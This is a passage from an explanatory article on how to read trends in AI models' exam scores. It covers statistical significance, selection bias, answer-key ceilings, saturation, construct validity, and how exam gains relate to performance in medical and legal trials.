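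Martínez was right that "top 10%" was misleading without the words "of February candidates". The best comparison group depends on the purpose. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (2024), Alexander recommends using first-time candidates in general, or only those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. He points out that candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so many stop preparing once they expect to pass. Even a correct percentile may therefore underestimate what people could do.

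The dispute matters less for tracking progress, because scores don't depend on the comparison group. OpenAI reported 213 for GPT-3.5 and 298 for GPT-4, a rise of 85 points. In percentiles, the same rise is from the 2nd to the 62nd among first-time candidates, and from the bottom to the 45th among those who passed. Percentiles also stretch the middle of the scale. Going from 280 to 290 puts a model ahead of another 12% of first-time candidates, while going from 360 to 370 adds only about 1%. A chart that has to use percentiles should name the comparison group and use the same table of results for every model.

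### How large a difference has to be

Two models that score 90% and 92% on the same paper may be equally good. For 600 items and scores near 90%, the smallest difference that we can reliably distinguish from luck is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 600) = 0.034

or about 3.4 points. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% level: if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large only one time in 20. The 2 is there because both scores contain luck.

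This formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate random samples of questions. But both models answered the same questions, and they tend to find many of the same ones hard. Comparing their answers item by item removes the luck they share. Here is an invented example with 600 items:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 532 | 8 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 40 |

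Model A scores 540 (90%) and Model B scores 552 (92%). By the first formula, this 2-point difference could easily be luck. But the models get the same result on 572 items, which don't help show which model is better. Of the remaining 28, only B is right on 20 and only A is right on 8. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.6% of the time. So the 2-point difference is fairly good evidence that B is better. This method is called McNemar's test, and it requires only the stored answers.

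It doesn't help much when there are few items. Kaliaperumal compared two ways of getting answers from one small model on 100 school mathematics problems. Taking the model's single most likely answer solved 58, and taking the most common of four sampled answers solved 62. The test gave a probability of 0.481, which implies that the second method solved 11 problems the first missed, and the first solved 7 the second missed. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by luck almost half the time.

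Item-by-item comparison also requires both models to have taken the same exam paper. If they took different papers, the error bar has to include the uncertainty in the difficulty correction. For example, if the correction has a standard error of 1.5 points, the error bar in the example grows from 3.4 points to about 4.5.

Many models give different answers on different attempts, which adds another kind of luck to their scores. Running a model several times measures this variation. In *Performance evaluation of GPT-4o on South Korean national exams*, GPT-4o took an exam for energy managers five times and scored between 78 and 83, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A single run could have given either extreme. The average of the five runs, 80.6, has a standard error of 0.8.

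But more runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of questions. Martínez ran GPT-4 on the 200 multiple-choice bar questions 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, with a 95% range of 74.7% to 76.4%. That range shows how precisely he measured GPT-4's score on those questions. A different set of 200 questions, equally hard on average, could easily give a score 3 points higher or lower. Repeats also don't account for the effect of the prompt. In further tests, a bare request for the answer gave 70.9% and a prompt with worked examples gave 79.5%, which is the difference between the 70th and the 95th percentile among July candidates.

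Charts of AI progress often plot only the best score at each date, which adds a bias. The top model in a group is usually both good and lucky. Suppose a researcher tests ten equally good models, each with a true score of 90%, on 600 items. If their luck is independent, the highest score will be about 91.9% on average. With only two models it would be 90.7%, and with fifty it would be 92.8%. A chart that had two models in its first year and fifty in its last would therefore rise by 2 points without any progress. (The real bias is probably smaller, since models share some of their luck.)

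Reporting only the best result from many prompts can also distort a trend line. Bommarito and Katz's 2022 study of the bar exam became known for GPT-3.5's score of 50.3%. Katz and colleagues explain that this score came from the best prompt and settings, and that the averages in the study's tables were between 42% and 46%. When they later tested the same model on a newer practice exam, it averaged 45.1%, and ChatGPT averaged 49.2%. A chart that put the old 50.3% next to ChatGPT's 49.2% would show a decline, while the averages on the newer exam show a gain of 4.1 points.

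The simplest way to avoid bias from choosing the prompt is to select it on old questions and keep it unchanged for the real test. The chart can show every model as a faint dot, with a line through the leaders. It also helps to test each new leader again on an exam paper that wasn't used to select it and plot that second score, which will be free of selection bias.

### What a flat line at the top means

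Every exam has a highest useful score, and it may be below 100%. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. The effect on a trend is larger than 2 points suggests:

| Share of questions the model really gets right | Score with 2% of keys wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88.2% |
| 95% | 93.1% |
| 99% | 97.0% |
| 99.9% | 97.9% |

Between the last two rows, the model makes a tenth as many real mistakes, but its score rises by less than one point. The table assumes that a model that knows the right answer never picks the key's wrong one. A score above the limit is a warning sign that the model has seen the answer key, because that is the easiest way to match the key's errors. Researchers who know of a few faulty keys can keep them in a separate file and check whether new models reproduce them.

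Some answer keys are merely debatable. On the first CFA level, GPT-5 lost a mark on a question about the Modigliani–Miller theorem, which holds that under certain conditions a company's value doesn't depend on how much it borrows. The question asked what the theorem's first proposition implies without taxes, and the key was that shareholders demand a higher return as borrowing increases. GPT-5 attributed this to the second proposition and chose the option that a higher cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt. The study counts this as a conceptual error, but GPT-5's answer is at least defensible. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 made only 18 mistakes in 540 questions, so a handful of disputes like this would make up a good part of its errors.

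The November 2025 test by Pyeon and colleagues at Chungnam National University shows how poorly an exam separates models that score near the top. Twenty-four models answered the 46 Korean mathematics questions, and several in the GPT-5 family got full marks, though only with certain combinations of language and input format. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen model scored above 97, and gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, scored 95.7.

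On 46 equally weighted questions, one mistake gives a score of 97.8 and two give 95.7. So only two questions separated the best models from one that answered the whole exam for about a cent. Even if GPT-5 got both right, that is no stronger evidence of greater ability than winning two coin tosses. The models probably did differ in ability, but this exam couldn't measure the difference. The scores are close together partly because the researchers chose 24 models that were all on a list of models highlighted for a difficult mathematics contest.

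A year later, two models got full marks on the entire entrance exam, according to an online dashboard described in Edaily's *AI도 수능 봤다”…오픈AI·구글 450점 만점, 한국 AI 성적은?* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 answered every mathematics question correctly in Jung's newspaper trial. A chart of the best mathematics score would therefore show 100 in both 2025 and 2026, which readers could easily mistake for a year without progress. Yet Kaliaperumal reports that the best Claude model's score on the software repair test SWE-bench Verified rose from 76.8% to 97.0% during the first eight months of that period. This multiplies the odds of success by about ten. The two scores may come from different test set-ups, but that could hardly explain a gain this large.

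A researcher can get more use out of an exam near its ceiling by plotting only the hardest questions. The models in the Chungnam test lost most of their marks on calculus and on the hardest questions, worth four points each. Plotting only those 23 questions would leave more room for improvement, but at a score of 90% the standard error would be over 6 percentage points. The exam has had the same structure since 2022, so a researcher could pool the hardest questions from five papers to reduce the error to just under 3 points, as long as the older papers weren't in the models' training data.

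Another option is to plot the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, such as 95%. GPT-5 used four to five times as many tokens to score 100 as it did to score 82.6 with less reasoning. A later model that scored 100 with far fewer tokens would be an improvement, but its score would be the same. Competition and cheaper hardware also lower prices, so this line measures the cost of using AI more than its capability.

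### When to end the series

McNemar's test gives a rule for when an exam paper has stopped being useful for comparing the best models. A later model can score better than the leader only by correctly answering questions the leader got wrong. Suppose the leader made five mistakes and the later model makes none. If the two models were equally good, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. With six mistakes, the figure is about 3%. So once the leader makes fewer than six mistakes, even a perfect score isn't significantly better at the 95% level. On the 46 Korean questions, that happens at a score of 89%. On 600 items it happens just above 99%, but mistakes caused by faulty answer keys don't count, so the practical limit is lower.

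At that point the line for the best models should end, with a note that the exam has reached its ceiling, instead of continuing flat. The series can go on for small or cheap models that still make many mistakes. It is best to start a harder exam well before then and run the same models on both for a year or two, so that there is a period when both exams can separate the leading models. Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE, an early language benchmark, could distinguish between leading models for about two years and MMLU for about four. At least one site that tracks MMLU scores has marked it as saturated and stopped counting it.

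Extending a straight line in percentage points to predict when AI will reach 100% assumes that the last few points are as easy to gain as the middle ones. If the line continues, it will also pass 100%, which is impossible. A straight line through the MMLU scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have forecast a perfect score by February 2024, but in December 2024 the score was 91.8%.

The same line in log-odds would have predicted about 96% for December 2024, which was still too high but at least a possible score. A log-odds line never reaches 100%, so we have to ask instead when models will reach 95% or 99%. Any answer assumes that the pace won't change and that the answer keys are accurate enough to allow such a score. For SWE-bench Verified, the odds on Kaliaperumal's line grow 5.8-fold a year. Starting from 97%, another year at that pace would bring the score to 99.5%, or one failure in 200 tasks.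 If more than one task in 200 is faulty, models could keep improving at the same pace without ever reaching that score.

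## Judging what a rising score says about ability outside the exam

A trend line built from unseen, properly linked papers shows that newer models answer a certain kind of exam question better than older ones did. People usually want to conclude more than that. Each claim in this table is stronger than the one above it:

| Claim about newer models | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| They answer questions like these better | Unseen papers, a correction for difficulty, and a gain larger than chance would produce |
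| They are more capable in general | Gains by the same models on tests that have little in common with the exam |
| They have more of the ability that the exam certifies in people | Better results on realistic tasks that call for the same knowledge and skills |
| They can do the job | Trials in workplaces that measure what happens to patients or clients |

Good exam data can establish only the claim in the top row. A medical board infers much more from a human candidate's passing score, treating it as a sign that the person is fit to practise. Whether a model's score supports the same inference is a question of construct validity.

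### Why a good score may mean less for a model

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of construct validity to a 1955 article by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Nobody can measure depression or medical knowledge directly, so testers check whether scores predict an outcome that matters, whether the items cover the whole subject, and whether people's scores differ because of the ability in question rather than something else. Samuel Messick later argued that this evidence bears on the conclusions people draw from a test rather than the test itself. An exam can therefore support a conclusion about a medical student without supporting the same conclusion about a model.

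Exams work for people because the skills that make someone competent tend to go together. A student who can name the right drug for a heart attack has usually spent years in lectures and on wards, and can probably also question a patient and notice when somebody is getting worse. A medical board can therefore test what is easy to test and infer the rest. A model may have learned the name of the drug from text without acquiring the other skills.

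Writing in AI Snake Oil in 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model has always seen something close to an exam question, so it can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. As a result, it would struggle with a new technology or court judgment. They cited the linguist Emily Bender's point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots. They added that professional exams, especially the bar exam, give too little weight to practical skills and too much to subject knowledge, which is "precisely the thing that language models are good at".

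The argument about shallow reasoning now looks weak, since models get full marks on new mathematics exams within days of the exams' release. Their stronger argument is that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work, so training on any bar questions could raise a model's score more than its usefulness. Using a brand-new exam prevents contamination but doesn't solve this problem. If companies train on more exam material every year, scores will rise faster than practical ability.

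People who assess pupils for a living have a similar objection. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* quotes Daniel Koretz, a Harvard professor of educational assessment, who wrote that test scores are "valuable only insofar as they support conclusions about the larger domains of interest". If one pupil drills on a dozen past papers and scores slightly higher than another who didn't, we can't be confident that the first will do better on a more advanced course. No More Marking argues that until we know how models pass exams, we can learn nothing useful from their passes, and that a trial period on the job would be a better test.

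That standard seems too strict. Examiners don't know exactly how human candidates reach their answers either, but they can still check whether people with high scores go on to do better work. Researchers can run the same check on models.

### What a trend can claim

Someone defending exam trends can accept most of this, because a trend implies only that ability has gone up, not that it has reached the level a certificate implies. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows whether a room is getting warmer. But exam scores work this way only if their error stays the same, and heavier training on exam questions could increase it.

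Exams are also imperfect guides to how people will perform, so it is unreasonable to expect a model's score to predict its work perfectly. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* says that an impressive exam result is not evidence that a model "(or a person)" can practise safely. But medical schools make up for the weakness of written exams with practical tests and years of supervised experience, and researchers have studied how licensing scores relate to doctors' later performance. A model that has only passed the written exam has had no practical tests or supervised experience, and no similar research relates its score to its later performance.

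The best argument for using exam trends is that exam scores tend to rise and fall with other measures of capability. Epoch AI's common scale, for example, describes results on 38 benchmarks fairly well with a single number for each model. *PACE* (2026) gives a reason to expect some agreement even with results on long practical tasks, because repairing software takes planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper tests measure those abilities too.

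### Exams agree with other exams

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, collected results for over 80 models on 37 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by the human ability each one was supposed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in the same order. They turned the rank correlation r between two benchmarks into a distance:

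d = √(2(1 − r))

The distance is 0 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and about 1.41 if the rankings are unrelated. Software then grouped the benchmarks that were close together.

For the 52 models with fewer than ten billion parameters, all six exam benchmarks fell into one cluster, including AGIEval, MMLU, and questions from China's university entrance exam. Every pair that didn't include the Chinese exam had a correlation above 0.7. But some abilities that go together in people did not go together in the models. Three tests of summarising fell into three different clusters, and a test of common sense in social situations had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.06 with two other common-sense tests.

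So a small model that does well on one exam will probably do well on another. This doesn't show that it will do well at work, because none of the 37 benchmarks involved advising a client or carrying a long task through to the end. Scores may correlate across exams because the exams measure a broad ability, or because the exams all consist of short questions with definite answers and models learn to handle that format.

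The results may also differ for today's leading models, which are much larger. Among 30 models with 10 to 20 billion parameters, the largest cluster grew from 24 tests to 34, which suggests abilities become more closely linked as models get larger. Zan and colleagues had too few very large models to check whether this continues.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) did include tests that resemble work. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain which scores rise and fall together. After adjusting for dates, it found one factor for work-like tasks, one for academic knowledge, and one for physics and hard reasoning. Four benchmarks of economic usefulness all depended most on the work factor. One of these was GDPval, in which judges compare the quality of work on professional tasks. Differences in format may explain part of the split, since the work tests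 involve many steps, tools or human judgement, while the academic tests are marked on single answers.

Adjusting for dates matters a great deal here. Suppose three models from 2023 and three from 2026 get these scores:

| | Exam scores | Scores on work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 models | 58, 60, 62 | 22, 20, 18 |
| 2026 models | 93, 95, 97 | 72, 70, 68 |

Across all six models, the correlation between exam and work scores is 0.99, because both scores rose between 2023 and 2026. Within each year, however, the model with the better exam score is worse at the work. The exam trend would therefore be a good guide to progress over the three years, but choosing a 2026 model by its exam score would mean choosing the one that is worse at the work.

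Studies differ on how well test scores predict performance on practical tasks. *APTBench* (2025) compared models' scores on general benchmarks, such as MMLU and school mathematics, with their scores on software repair and customer-service tasks, and found mostly weak, negative correlations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.67 between GDPval scores and scores on its own synthetic tests for the same occupations. In most cases, these tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as existing capability benchmarks did, so a test designed around the occupation is probably a better guide than a general exam.

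A large rise in exam scores over several years is fairly good evidence that models have become more capable in general, especially if the same models also improved on tests of practical work, but a gap of a few points between two new models is very weak evidence about which is more useful.

### The same medicine outside the exam

Models usually do worse on practical medical tests than on exams. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests and 45% to 69% on practice-style ones. The two groups contain different tasks with different marking schemes, so the gap is less informative than it looks. Practical scores could also be rising as fast as exam scores, even though they are lower.

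Studies that keep the medical content the same and change the format are more useful. Gong and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when the model had to talk with the patient. *Generative artificial intelligence in medical education* (Xie, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) describes a study in which models' performance fell by an average of 39.43% when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. People's performance fell by much less, so a model and a person with equal multiple-choice scores may not have equal knowledge.

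Alaa and colleagues compared exam questions with real patients. For each question in MedQA, the collection of US-style licensing questions, they found ten hospital notes in which a doctor's plan mentioned the drug or diagnosis that was the correct answer. They then tested seven models on both. The last column below is a calculation from their figures, assuming that the exam score covers the same questions as the patient notes:

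| Model | MedQA score | All real cases | Real cases where it got the matching question right | Real cases where it got the question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | About 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | About 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | About 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | About 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | About 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | About 39% |
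| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | About 11% |

For most of these models, correct exam answers were clearly related to success in practice. JSL MedLlama succeeded on about half of the real cases when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, and on less than a fifth when it hadn't. These results, in the last two columns, suggest that Alaa and colleagues were too pessimistic when they compared the third and fourth columns and concluded that a correct exam answer does little to predict success with patients.

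The exam was still a poor way to rank the models. Their scores on MedQA and on real cases had a correlation of about −0.06, or about 0.2 without GPT-4, which often gave no answer to the hospital notes. Seven models are too few to be sure, and matching cases by drug or diagnosis is crude, because a doctor may mention a drug for a reason unrelated to the exam question.

### From single questions to whole cases

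Treating a patient takes several decisions in a row, and one bad decision can spoil the rest. Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, collected 189 cases from China's medical licensing exams of 2017 to 2021. Each case had two to four questions, 473 in all, on matters such as the diagnosis and then the treatment. A model solved a case only if it got every question right:

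| Model | Questions right | Whole cases right | Whole cases expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The drop from questions to cases is a practical limitation of the models, as Cha and colleagues say, but the last column shows that it follows from arithmetic. If a model gets 90% of single questions right and its errors are independent, it will get three in a row right 73% of the time (0.9³). A human candidate with the same score and independent errors would have the same drop, and the study had no human group for comparison.

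The study also couldn't show whether models lose track of a case, because each question came in a separate conversation. A wrong diagnosis in one answer couldn't affect the next. In a real consultation, one error could lead to others, or a test result could reveal the mistake.

Small gains near the top of an exam could make a large difference to long tasks. If a job takes ten independent steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets 90% of steps right will finish about 35% of jobs correctly. At 95% it will finish about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. This effect begins to appear in the study's Qwen models, where the largest scored 15 points higher than the smallest on questions and 28 points higher on whole cases.

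### Trials with patients and doctors

In practice, a person often describes the problem to the model and interprets its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a web search.

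On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the group without them. The models also didn't help people choose the right kind of care.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, but they also suggested wrong ones, and people weren't good at telling which were right. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

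Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Some topics had very few questions, which would weaken any correlation. Tinnitus had only six, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 16 points. Still, a licensing exam presents all the relevant facts in an organized way, so there is little reason to expect it to measure how well a model gets those facts from a worried patient.

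Doctors don't always benefit much either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, reviewed in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists made fewer errors with help from AMIE, a specialised medical model, but they found significant made-up details in 6.5% of its responses.

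*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, a model that commented on their notes. Expert reviewers found that officers with the model were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each.

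Patients' outcomes didn't clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even this large trial could have missed a modest benefit. Experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 urgent warnings to be safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5%.

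These trials are good evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee better care. They are much weaker evidence about whether care improves as scores rise, because they mostly compare people with and without a model. To test that, researchers need to compare how well people do the same work with an older model and a newer one.

### Legal work from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro

No legal trial has quite that design, but three trials involving the law professor Daniel Schwarcz come close. Each randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without AI, and the models got better from one trial to the next:

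| When | Model | Students | Quality with AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | GPT-4 | 60 | From 0.07 lower to 0.24 higher on a 4-point scale | 12% to 32% less |
| Autumn 2024 | o1-preview | 127 | About 10% to 28% higher on four of six tasks | 12% to 28% less on five of six tasks |
| Published 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 100 | 50% to 70% higher when combining legal sources | Less |

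*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 in which students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. They worked much faster with the model, but the quality of their work barely improved. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) found clear gains in quality with o1-preview, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, and called this a marked contrast with the GPT-4 results.

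Exam scores had risen as well. *From Small to Large* reports that GPT-4 scored 86.1% on MedQA in 2023, and Gong and colleagues report 96% for o1-preview. Alaa and colleagues got only 71% from GPT-4 in their own test, so the size of the gain is uncertain. MedQA tests medicine, not law, but the rise fits the general pattern of better exam results followed by better help with practical work.

LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that most of the improvement in the 2024 trial was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three tasks. There was little sign of better accuracy, and work done with o1-preview contained 11 made-up items. The model didn't improve the students' drafts of a non-disclosure agreement.

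Students in the most recent trial first combined a set of legal sources, with or without Gemini. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that those who had used Gemini also did better on the next task, when nobody could use AI. Finally, everyone used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak memos but made some strong ones worse. The benefit of a better model therefore still depended on who used it and for what.

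The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. The tasks changed between trials, and students may have become better at using AI by 2026. A percentage gain also depends on where the marking scale starts. According to *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, the registration of the 2024 trial, professors graded each aspect of the work from 1 to 7. A rise from 4 to 5 on that scale is 25%, but the same rise on a scale from 0 to 6 would be from 3 to 4, or 33%.

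Even so, the change from almost no gain in quality to large gains is probably too big for these differences to explain. It is the best evidence here that progress on exams also extended to practical work, but we can't use it to predict how much practical improvement will come with a given rise in exam scores.

### Wording for an invented trend line

Suppose a researcher gives models each new paper of a pharmacists' licensing exam from 2023 to 2026. None of the models has seen the questions in advance, and archived models link the papers. On the 2023 scale, the best score rises from 62% to 93%. The table adds evidence one row at a time:

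| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| The trend line alone | "On new questions of equal difficulty, the best model's error rate fell from 38% to 7%." | "AI has become 50% better at pharmacy." |
| The same models also improved on unrelated tests, including long practical tasks | "The exam gains were part of a broader improvement in capability." | "The model with the highest exam score in 2026 is the most capable one." |
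| The best models of 2023 and 2026 also checked 500 real prescriptions, and found 55% and 80% of the dangerous errors | "The newer model is also better at finding dangerous errors in prescriptions like these." | "The newer model is as competent as a licensed pharmacist." |
| In a randomised trial at 40 pharmacies, fewer errors reached patients when pharmacists used the 2026 model | "The model helped pharmacists at these pharmacies prevent errors." | "The model can do a pharmacist's job." |

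Supporting the last claim would require the model to do the whole job, including talking to patients and dealing with incomplete records, with results at least as good as a pharmacist's. If the pharmacy trial instead found no significant difference, the researcher should report the range of effects consistent with the data. A trial small enough to miss a useful benefit can't show that the model made no difference.
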